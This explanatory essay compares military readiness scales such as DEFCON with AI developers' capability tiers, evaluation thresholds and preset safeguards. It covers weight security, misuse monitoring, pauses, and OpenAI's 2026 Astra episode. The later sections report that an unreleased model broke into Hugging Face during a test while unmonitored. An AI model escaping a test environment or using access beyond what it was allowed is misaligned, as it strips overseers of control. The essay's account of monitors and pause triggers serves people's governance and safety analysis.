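The regional commander sets a minimum level. A base commander may go above it but needs permission to go below it. The base commander may also stay at Bravo and add a few measures from the Charlie list. Because the measures are numbered, the order can be short and the guards can look up exactly what it means. Commanders also vary some measures at random so that someone watching the gate cannot learn the routine.

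Shapiro and Cohen also proposed tying terror alerts to set measures, but on a military base the commander can order the measures. They note that President Bush's 2002 directive on the color-coded system excluded military facilities. A soldier on a base could therefore look up the measures for the current force protection condition (FPCON), while the police chief in a nearby town had no protocol for an orange alert.

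The scale for computer networks used to be called INFOCON. The Joint Chiefs introduced a successor in 2015, and the current version is the cyberspace protection condition, or CPCON. It runs from 5 to 1, again with 1 the most serious. As the number falls, network staff focus on fewer functions, until at CPCON 1 they protect only the critical ones.

In 2006 the Defense Department described INFOCON as based on readiness rather than on the threat. That makes sense for networks, because an intruder may be inside one for months before anyone detects the threat. The military has a separate scale for concern, the watch condition or WATCHCON. John Kirby, then the Pentagon's press secretary, said in 2021 that it "basically expresses a combatant commander's concern about a potential threat." A commander can therefore report growing concern without ordering forces to a higher state of readiness.

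### Twelve minutes at Strategic Air Command

Historians at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, kept a log of the October 1973 alert. Egypt and Syria were at war with Israel. On October 24 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Washington that Moscow might send in troops on its own to enforce a cease-fire. The White House responded by ordering a worldwide DEFCON 3 alert.

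According to Strategic Air Command's *Chronology Middle East Crisis* (1973), the Joint Chiefs declared the alert at 12:30 a.m. Washington time on October 25, and the command alerted its units at 12:42. The Joint Chiefs sent an account of the situation about three hours later. The crews were already carrying out the order by then, and no one had needed to convince them first that Brezhnev was serious.

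The written measures didn't fit the situation perfectly, so headquarters spent the next few hours scaling them back. Its manual called for recalling reconnaissance staff from leave, but headquarters told units not to. Five missile launchers in Wyoming, which crews were already taking out of service for modernization, stayed off alert. Headquarters also told units to keep sending aircraft for major maintenance unless they heard otherwise. Adjusting the written measures was still much faster than devising a response from scratch at one in the morning would have been.

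During the alert, 99.5% of US intercontinental missiles were on high alert, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. Crews keep most of these missiles ready to launch on an ordinary day, so the alert raised the share less than the figure might suggest.

One accident shows how well the crews had rehearsed. On the afternoon of October 25, workmen at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan were working on a klaxon at the base softball field when they accidentally set off the klaxons in the bomber crews' building. The crews went to their aircraft and started the engines before the command post called them back. People with this much practice respond to a false alarm as fast as to a real one, so somebody has to be able to cancel the order quickly.

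Someone could mistake a drill for the real thing, so each DEFCON level has a second name for use in exercises, according to the *Encyclopedia of WW3*, a hobbyists' site that draws on the political scientist Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. An officer who hears "Cocked Pistol" knows it is practice. The names don't help an adversary watching from outside. In 1983 a misunderstanding over the military exercise Able Archer became one of the late Cold War's nuclear scares.

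Lowering the level was also straightforward. On the afternoon of October 26, about a day and a half after the alert began, Strategic Air Command reported that it had completed the required actions and its alert force was back to normal. Other commands may have taken longer, since the Joint Chiefs were still sending cables about changes in alert status on October 31. Even so, the alert lasted days, while the last orange alert for aviation lasted years. A high DEFCON is expensive and tiring, and the person who ordered it can end it with another order.

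The alert of October 1969 is a clear case of a military obeying a readiness order without being persuaded of the need for it. President Nixon secretly told the Pentagon to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces, hoping to worry the Soviet Union into helping him end the Vietnam War. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was never briefed on the purpose. Strategic Air Command still put its bombers on higher alert, and at the end of the alert it flew nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a stretch.

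The great strength of a military trigger is that the chain of command will act on it without needing to believe in the threat. This is also a risk, because a foolish order will be carried out as smoothly as a wise one. A state that doubted a terror alert could ignore it, as Utah did, but an Air Force wing has to follow a readiness order.

### Did leaders know what they were ordering?

The Pentagon first used DEFCON for a crisis in May 1960, when the scale was six months old. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had walked out of a summit meeting in Paris. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, raised the alert level from 4 to 3. Burr and Kimball (2022) explain in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* that officials feared the Soviets might move against the United States or its European allies, and that Gates thought the step "prudent."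 Gates was judging Soviet intentions, and a different secretary could reasonably have waited.

The alert was very brief. The documents that Burr and Kimball cite include two messages that the Joint Chiefs sent on May 16, one to the US Army attaché in Ottawa and one to the American commander in Europe. The archive's label links the second message to the press. Whatever Gates intended, the Joint Chiefs had to think about an ally and journalists within a day or so of the order.

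The alert during the Cuban missile crisis went further. President Kennedy had ordered a naval blockade of Cuba after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles there. A memorandum by Air Force chief of staff Curtis LeMay, published in a National Security Archive collection (2020), documents the decision to put Strategic Air Command at DEFCON 2 on October 24, 1962. No US force is known to have ever been on higher alert.

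General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, sent his alert message over open radio channels without scrambling it, according to *SAC Orders Alert to DEFCON-2* (2015), a post on the history blog JFK+50. Anyone with the right receiver could listen, including the Soviets, so the order that told American crews to get ready for war was also a message to Moscow. Even a perfect written list of measures for DEFCON 2 could leave the choice of radio channel to a general.

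Burr and Kimball write that the Soviets raised their own alert levels, though not as far as the Americans did. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted war, but with so many weapons at high readiness, an accident or a miscalculation could have started one. Fear of that pushed both men toward a settlement, so the alert, whose stated purpose was to get forces ready, may have helped end the crisis partly by making it more dangerous.

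Some of that month's preparations were much quieter. Air & Space Magazine reports that on October 27 Pierre Salinger, Kennedy's press secretary, received an envelope for his wife. If she found out that he had gone into hiding, she was to open it and follow the instructions for getting out of the city.

It isn't clear that the president took part in ordering the October 1973 alert. Burr and Kimball write that Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, and the National Security Council ordered it, and that Nixon was drunk at the time. In an earlier account, Burr wrote that Kissinger and James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, gave the order, and said more cautiously that Nixon was "apparently indisposed." The Nixon Foundation (2014) credits Nixon with the decision and quotes his memoirs, in which he recalled wanting action, "even the shock of a military alert."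 The bomber crews carried out the order whoever gave it. A trigger that works through command authority is only as reliable as the rule about who holds that authority, and that night the rule seems to have been loose.

According to Burr, Kissinger also wrongly expected the alert to stay secret. The worldwide order reached a very large number of people, many of whom could tell family, neighbors or reporters, and word spread quickly from military units to the press. On October 26, *The New York Times* ran a story about unusual activity at bases in its area and another that explained the five levels of readiness. *The Washington Post* described how soldiers at Fort Meade, Maryland, were reacting.

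Strategic Air Command sent its press guidance at 6 a.m. on October 25, five and a half hours after the order. The guidance told commanders to brief everyone to say nothing and refer reporters to headquarters. Such a rule can keep people from explaining an alert, but it does not hide the extra activity around a base. A few days later the command itself announced that it had moved about 70 B-52 bombers home from the western Pacific.

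The alert was immediately controversial. Nixon was fighting for his presidency over the Watergate scandal, and critics connected the alert to it, much as many Americans later suspected political motives behind the orange alerts of 2004. Using a military scale did not protect the White House from suspicion, but it meant that the suspicion did not affect what the units did.

### A private trigger that others can see

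In the early hours of October 25 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told commanders that the American response to Brezhnev included a "signal of elevation in force readiness." The alert was meant both to prepare forces and to be noticed in Moscow, so it could not be secret. Preparations that the Soviets could see would also be visible to people living near American bases.

Such signals were common. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) describes American leaders of the 1950s and early 1960s as relying almost by reflex on displays of force, ostensibly to deter adversaries or support diplomacy. In 1959, Canadian officials were increasingly worried that flights by nuclear-armed American bombers might start a war.

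There is less evidence that the signals worked. Burr and Kimball think that Brezhnev was bluffing in 1973 and that Kissinger overreacted. The alert disconcerted the Soviets, but they did not respond to it. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarizes later research that similarly describes Soviet behavior in the war as "bad crisis management" rather than an attempt to undermine American influence. If Moscow never meant to send troops, the alert was not the reason that none came. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, called the episode "probably the most dangerous moment" of the second half of the Cold War, according to Bunk, a history website.

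Nixon's 1969 alert had the opposite problem, since it may have been too quiet to convey a clear message. Nixon wanted to jar Moscow without alarming it, and to keep the alert secret from the American public. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, interpret it as a message to Moscow and Hanoi that Nixon would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. If so, it failed, because the Soviets did not help with Vietnam. Burr and Kimball suggest that Moscow may have found the alert pointless or not credible because there was no crisis between the two countries at the time. State Department historians with access to the full classified record could not definitively explain the alert's purpose.

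An organization that ties actions to a level should therefore assume that outsiders will work out the level from the actions. If an AI developer called in its security staff overnight and cut off access to a model, its customers would notice within minutes, and rivals and anyone trying to steal the model might also draw conclusions. The company would need to have its public explanation ready before it gave the order, unlike Strategic Air Command, which took five and a half hours to tell its people to say "no comment."

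The alternative is to separate the two functions as far as possible. The random measures at military bases do this in a small way, because someone who sees extra guards can't tell whether the threat has changed. An AI developer might do the same by running security drills often enough that a real alert doesn't stand out.

### Outside the chain of command

A serious objection to copying DEFCON is that no one has military-style authority over separate companies or governments. NORAD's history supports this objection. The United States and Canada had put their air defenses under a single commander, which is about as close as two governments come to sharing a chain of command. Even so, they agreed in 1959 that when readiness had to rise during international tension and the political stakes were high, their military chiefs would first consult their political leaders and reach agreement. The two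 countries would also agree on whether to tell the public, and in what words.

NORAD could not adopt the American scale on its own either, because the Joint Chiefs' order bound US commands and NORAD was binational. For the time being it kept its own levels and matched each of them to a DEFCON in its messages to Washington. In January 1960 it asked the Canadian chiefs to approve a draft regulation adopting the new scale. The two governments therefore had a translation table, a promise to consult and an agreement about publicity. Such arrangements are useful but slow. In October 1973 Kissinger was on the telephone to the British ambassador at 1:03 a.m., 33 minutes after the Joint Chiefs had declared the alert, which was too late for consultation.

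The objection is much weaker inside a single company. A chief executive can put a security officer in charge of the company's response and tell everyone else to follow that officer's instructions. Engineers who disagree can argue afterward. The company can write down, number and rehearse the measures, and it doesn't need to persuade its staff that the danger is real.

Military readiness levels are an imperfect model for AI companies. A soldier who refuses an order risks a court-martial, while an engineer risks a job and can probably find another. Companies also depend on outsiders bound only by contract, such as cloud providers. The bigger difference is that a chief executive who halts a release might lose a lot of sales, while a general who raises the readiness level loses none. The chief executive is also free to decide that the threshold hasn't quite been reached.

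A company could deal with this by letting someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch raise the level, and by requiring the board's consent to lower it. Force protection conditions work similarly, since a base commander can always do more than the regional minimum but needs permission to do less.

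## How an AI developer decides which tier a model has reached

An AI company has to decide whether a new model is dangerous before the model has done any damage. Its leaders work from a written description of a dangerous ability, a set of test results, and senior colleagues' opinions about what the results mean. The tests are usually less conclusive than the word "threshold" implies.

### From test scores to a signature

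Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks model abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. It defines a High and a Critical capability threshold in each area. A model that reaches High for biology or cybersecurity needs strong safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development at that point until it had specified them.

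OpenAI staff first run automated tests and try to bring out everything the model can do. They use its most powerful settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request. Each test has an "indicative threshold," a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the High or Critical tier. The company treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

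OpenAI sends the scores to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive," such as a laboratory study or testing by outside specialists. It has no equivalent of the fire managers' staffing table. The scores do not bind the panel, which weighs all the evidence and how far it trusts the tests.

The panel sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision about release and may act without the panel. The same leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, so the board is the main internal check on an executive who wants to avoid a High rating.

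Other developers also rely on judgment. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Anthropic's policy no longer names in advance the tests that would show a model has crossed a biological threshold. Anthropic makes that case for each model in its system card. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board, can request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that end with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

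### What the thresholds say

Each threshold is a short written description. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity describes a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations," for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and a model reaches the one for cybersecurity when it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale." Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.

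OpenAI defines its threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by what would happen in the world if attackers had the model. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold and not Google DeepMind's. A tester can watch a model break into a computer, but applying Google DeepMind's definition also requires estimating how many attackers would use the model and how much more damage they would do with it.

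The companies' lists overlap only in part. This is how they compared on weapons and cybersecurity in spring 2026:

| Ability | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon | High | Critical capability level | Lower threshold |
| Helping experts make a far more dangerous new one | Critical | None | Upper threshold |
| Scaling up cyberattacks | High | Critical capability level | None |
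| Attacking well-defended systems without human help | Critical | None | None |

Google DeepMind added another kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas in April 2026.

OpenAI used to have "low" and "medium" ratings, which triggered no action. It dropped them in 2025 because they had played no part in running the framework. OpenAI brought back a bottom tier in 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. Tier 1 for biology covers a model that gives little or no advantage over public sources. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of High and Critical but concern smaller harms. The Preparedness Framework is about thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. In August, OpenAI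 announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the document no longer fit the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

A developer may also judge that a model fits a threshold's wording without posing the danger the threshold was meant to capture. In April 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" teams such as moderately resourced expert groups make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic conceded that this description, read literally, fit Opus 4.7 and "many models already." Anthropic still rated the model below the threshold because the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind. It said it would probably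 revise the wording, and the revision took effect on May 26.

Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but outsiders can't rely much on a trigger if the company that wrote it can disregard its plain meaning and then change the text.

### Acting before the answer is clear

Tests can't show exactly when a model reaches a tier, so developers try to err on the early side. One method is to set an alarm below the real threshold. Google DeepMind, for example, runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds that a model should reach before it reaches the critical capability level. The company also applies safeguards before that level, and the margin gives its staff time to build them.

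*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting where the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to work toward a common standard for risk tiers. It recommends a safety margin proportional to the possible measurement error, with a wider margin in the higher tiers, where a mistake would do more harm.

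That advice assumes someone knows how large the error is. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give warning well before a model trained at six times the scale could cross the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. The company judged the risk minimal and amended its policy to note the problem.

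The other method is to assume that a model has reached a tier whenever the developer can't tell whether it has. OpenAI explains that such doubt is common because some tests can show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but a high score on them doesn't prove that it has. A model that can't answer textbook questions about growing a pathogen surely can't coach a novice through doing it, but a model that answers them well might or might not be able to. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and the company can no longer confidently rule out that they have reached the threshold, or prove that they have.

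Running only a few trials adds to the doubt about which tier a model has reached. Suppose a model would complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of five. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Ten failures are therefore fairly weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter set of protections in its policy, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It did so because it could no longer rule this out, as it had been able to do for its earlier models.

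Anthropic had been preparing since at least October 2024, when it published plans for four layers of protection against misuse: checks on who gets special access, filters that read requests and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. It also planned to require more than one person to authorize access to the model's weights. Earlier in May 2025, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor.

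Anthropic made the ASL-3 decision as a precaution and called it provisional. Eleven months later, the company still applied ASL-3 to Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI follows the same rule. In 2025 it treated GPT-5 as High for biology without "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. It did so again with its Astra model in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1 the company had judged that the model met the Critical threshold.

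The rule shifts the burden of proof to employees who want to launch a model without safeguards. They have to show that the model isn't dangerous. As a result, some harmless models will have filters that get in the way of legitimate biologists.

The rule still depends on what a company means by "ruling out." In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like." It nevertheless determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to the document that crossing the threshold would have required.

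### One test, two policies

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a model that could carry out a long cyberattack from start to finish. Anterola and colleagues use the pair to show what difference a written threshold makes. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. No model from before 2026 had completed it:

| Model | Date | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
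|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity. The company put safeguards on the release, started a program to give trusted users more access, and published the test results in a system card.

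Mythos Preview did better on the test, but its result triggered nothing because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. In an earlier version, Anthropic had warned that advanced hacking ability could pose serious risks, but added that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the category without settling either. Anterola and colleagues judged that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High.

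Anthropic restricted the model anyway, citing the jump in hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organizations, which were to use the model to secure their software. Anthropic was arguably the more cautious of the two companies despite having no threshold, but its policy did not require that caution. On April 2, five days before the announcement, it had clarified that it remained free to pause development or take other measures that the policy didn't require. Someone who read the policy in March could not have predicted the restriction, and Anthropic would not have broken a promise by selling the model to everyone.

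The scores are less precise than they look. An earlier report by the institute that April recorded three complete attacks out of ten for Mythos Preview. The gap between six and two could also be luck, since two equally good models would split eight successes at least that unevenly about one time in six. The change from no complete attacks to some is much better evidence than the ranking.

Hacking ability also has several parts. An outside analysis that Anterola and colleagues cite found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), but that its lead in discovering the flaws was less clear.

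### What a usable trigger needs

A threshold can work as a trigger only if staff can observe when a model meets it, and the model meets it before doing harm. Two assessors examining the same model should also reach the same answer. These requirements conflict. For example, a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research in two ways. The "leading indicator" is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. This could come early, but assessors could disagree about whether an agent qualifies. The "lagging indicator" is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is easier to check, but by then AI research would have been speeding up for months.

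Assessors can also disagree about wording that looks precise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that compresses two years of progress into one, the same threshold that later caused confusion in the company's stock-market prospectus. Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean either that AI's capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double the pace of progress, since experiments also take computing power. In version 3.1, about five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities.

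Caputo and colleagues would rather define tiers by expected harm, as engineers in aviation and nuclear power do. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not. Where such estimates aren't possible, they would use scenarios, and if those failed too, tiers based only on a model's abilities. They think cybersecurity might suit the numerical approach, because organizations already report attacks and small AI-assisted attacks should appear before large ones.

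Anterola and colleagues tried that approach a year later. For each kind of attack they multiplied three quantities:

Expected harm = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

The researchers then compared the total with and without the AI model. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and calculated that giving the public a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm. To get the extra harm below $1 billion, a benchmark they took from Californian law, a developer would have to cut the model's exposure to attackers to about 1.5% of what public access allows. But the true cost of cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the researchers chose many of the other inputs themselves. Their proposed trigger doesn't use the dollar figures. So even in a promising area,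 developers can use such estimates to explain why a model is worrying, but not yet to decide when to act.

They found too little evidence in biology to propose any figure, but the same method shows why the biological thresholds are so hard to apply. Making and using a weapon takes several steps, and the overall chance of success is the chances of all the steps multiplied together. Suppose a novice has a 30% chance of getting the planning right and, after that, a 1% chance of managing the rest, for an overall chance of 0.3%. If a model raises the planning chance to 90%, the overall chance becomes 0.9%. One assessor could report that the model had tripled the danger, and another that novices would still almost always fail. Both could reasonably claim to be applying the words "significantly help" correctly.

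Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard for cybersecurity. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the number of runs in advance and give the model 100 million tokens (units of text) per run. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have triggered this requirement. Outside testers could check the result, but no authority could yet enforce the requirement.

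To keep one lucky run from deciding the matter, the researchers calculate a confidence interval for the success rate and require its lower end to be above zero. This doesn't work as they intend. With the method they chose, the Clopper-Pearson interval, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. For one success in ten runs it is about 0.25%. The rule therefore amounts to "one success is enough," and the chance that it fires is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the model's true success rate and n is the number of runs:

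| True success rate | Chance of firing in 10 runs | Chance of firing in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99% |

If two teams each ran ten trials on a model with a 5% success rate, they would disagree almost half the time about whether it had succeeded at least once. With fifty trials each, they would disagree about 14% of the time. Running more trials would improve agreement more than a better formula would. It would also trigger the alarm at a lower level of ability, which is the purpose of an early-warning margin.

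The fixed token budget helps testers compare models, but attackers can use more tokens. Performance improved by as much as 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it showed no sign of leveling off. A model that fails every test run might therefore succeed with a larger budget.

Caputo and colleagues leave open what should happen once a model is in a high tier. A regulator could let the company choose any mix of safeguards that brings the estimated risk down to an acceptable level, which gives companies a reason to find cheaper safeguards. Or it could require particular safeguards whatever they cost, which may be better while the science is immature or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. Required safeguards suit a trigger better because an inspector can check whether the company has put them in place, whereas experts may never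 agree on an estimate of risk.

The experts at Oxford also wanted to count a model's benefits eventually, but found them even harder to measure than its risks. Caputo and colleagues are firmer about who should choose the cutoffs, and want governments and public deliberation to settle how much risk is acceptable.

Timing may be the weakest point of the current thresholds. OpenAI's framework requires the full set of automated tests before deployment, and many of its safeguards for the High tier apply at release. But in July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. A trigger tied to release comes too late if a model does harm before then. Caputo and colleagues recommend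 assigning a preliminary tier before training starts, based on forecasts from the planned computing power and data, and then testing the model during and after training.

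## What AI companies do when a tier is reached

Current safety frameworks contain six main types of preset action for when a company decides that a model has reached a tier: security for the model's weights, limits on what the model will do for users, monitoring, restricted release, delay and pause. Engineers can take months to build the protections, whereas a delay or pause requires only a decision but can cost the company far more.

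OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August and September 2026 is the fullest test so far of whether a company follows its own written policy.

### Six types of preset action

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 includes all six types, and for each it leaves an important question open:

| Type | What OpenAI lists | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Security for weights | Strong logins, limited staff access, round-the-clock checks of security logs, outside audits | How skilled a thief the controls should stop |
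| Limits on use | Training the model to refuse, removing dangerous knowledge from it | What share of dangerous requests may get through |
| Monitoring | Automated detectors, human review, bans | How fast staff must respond |
| Restricted release | Identity checks, trusted customers first, gradual widening | Who counts as trusted |
| Delay | No release of a High model until its safeguards are good enough | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
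| Pause | A halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | What those safeguards are |

OpenAI's usual test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gives dozens of examples in an appendix, but says they are illustrative and not a checklist. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment." That is a little harsh, since staff can learn from the examples what kind of evidence to collect, but an outsider could hardly use them to show that OpenAI had done too little.

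Amazon's promise of appropriate safeguards is similarly loose, and Google DeepMind leaves part of its response to be decided after a model reaches an alert threshold. At that point, according to the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, one or more of the company's governance bodies review and approve a response plan, whereas a fire dispatcher has an approved plan before the fire starts.

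G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, sets separate levels for protections on a model in use (deployment levels) and protection against theft (security levels). Securing the servers doesn't prevent customers from asking the model for harmful help, and filters can't stop a thief who has the weights. A model that a company uses only in-house might need light filters but very strong security. With a single scale, the company would have to raise both together or argue about exceptions.

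Military crews also rehearse their preset actions. In the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority and chose instead to have teams continuously attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. Those attacks are valuable, but they don't give managers practice at stopping a training run.

Promises to pause have become less common as more companies have published frameworks. METR's early comparison of three developers' policies listed conditions for halting development as a common element, but by the end of 2025 only eight of twelve frameworks included them. Anthropic withdrew its commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

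OpenAI kept its commitment, but the framework's appendix of examples covered only the High tier. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The company therefore had the least guidance for its most dangerous tier. American officials had the same problem when they rehearsed a red terror alert. Anthropic, by contrast, had outlined its stricter protections well before it applied them to Claude Opus 4.

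The framework also lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its public posts about Astra.

### A pause that no tier caused

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The company immediately stopped its most capable models from doing research jobs in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked the remaining jobs one at a time.

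OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

OpenAI has explained the two-week pause in slightly different ways. In an August 18 post, it described the pause as part of its response to both the July incident and the finding about Astra. According to Forlini, the company told journalists the same day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the break-in. On September 1, OpenAI wrote more plainly that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its systems.

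The timing supports the September version. Axios reported that in the week of August 7, before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, OpenAI staff told a security conference that they were already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security."

The framework did not require the pause in training. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working, the framework calls for it to check the evidence and review the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group can also fast-track its review of an urgent risk.

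### Astra, step by step

The table separates what the framework required from what the company decided at the time:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main cause | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some training for two weeks | The incident | No |
| August 7 | Paused Astra work that fell short of new controls | Possible Critical rating | In part; OpenAI chose how much to pause |
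| August 18 | Described slower training and a plan to rewrite the framework | The incident and Astra | It had planned an update, but for before any model reached Critical |
| August 28 | Restarted its large training run | New controls in place | No rule covered the restart in detail |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient | Test results | Yes |
| September 3 | Released Astra with limits | The Critical rating | It required safeguards; OpenAI chose which |
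| September 20–October 1 | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | Another security incident | No |
| September 28 | Confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's conduct in tests | No published rule set the bar |

OpenAI's first conclusion about Astra, reached on the night of August 6 after several days of tests, was that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities. It announced this the next day. OpenAI said it was stepping up tests of its safeguards, bringing in stricter security and pausing only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

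It is debatable whether this was the halt that the framework called for. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High for biology when it wasn't sure the model had reached that level, so it arguably should have treated Astra as Critical and stopped all development until it had a Critical standard. It could also be argued that the halt did not yet apply, because the framework requires extra safeguards during development for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI could also argue that it specified the standard when it listed the new controls, which would have ended the halt on the day it began.

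Axios described the slowdown as required by OpenAI's framework. That is fair, because the framework did require a response, but OpenAI decided how large it would be. The framework favors a smaller response, since the advisory group must try to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible."

OpenAI also did several things that day that it had never promised to do. The framework commits it to publishing information about its most important releases, but not to announcing a suspicion about an unreleased model. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organizations to test Astra, although the framework calls for outside testing only where OpenAI decides a release warrants it.

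On August 18, many Astra jobs were still on hold because of the possible Critical rating, while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI already monitored all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of the finding on August 7, it extended that monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security to work involving Astra.

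The monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that it uses about 20% as much as the monitored models use to produce their output. Its share of the company's total computing is much smaller, because the system doesn't monitor everything.

The August 18 post also described a new trigger that is far more exact than the halt clause. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

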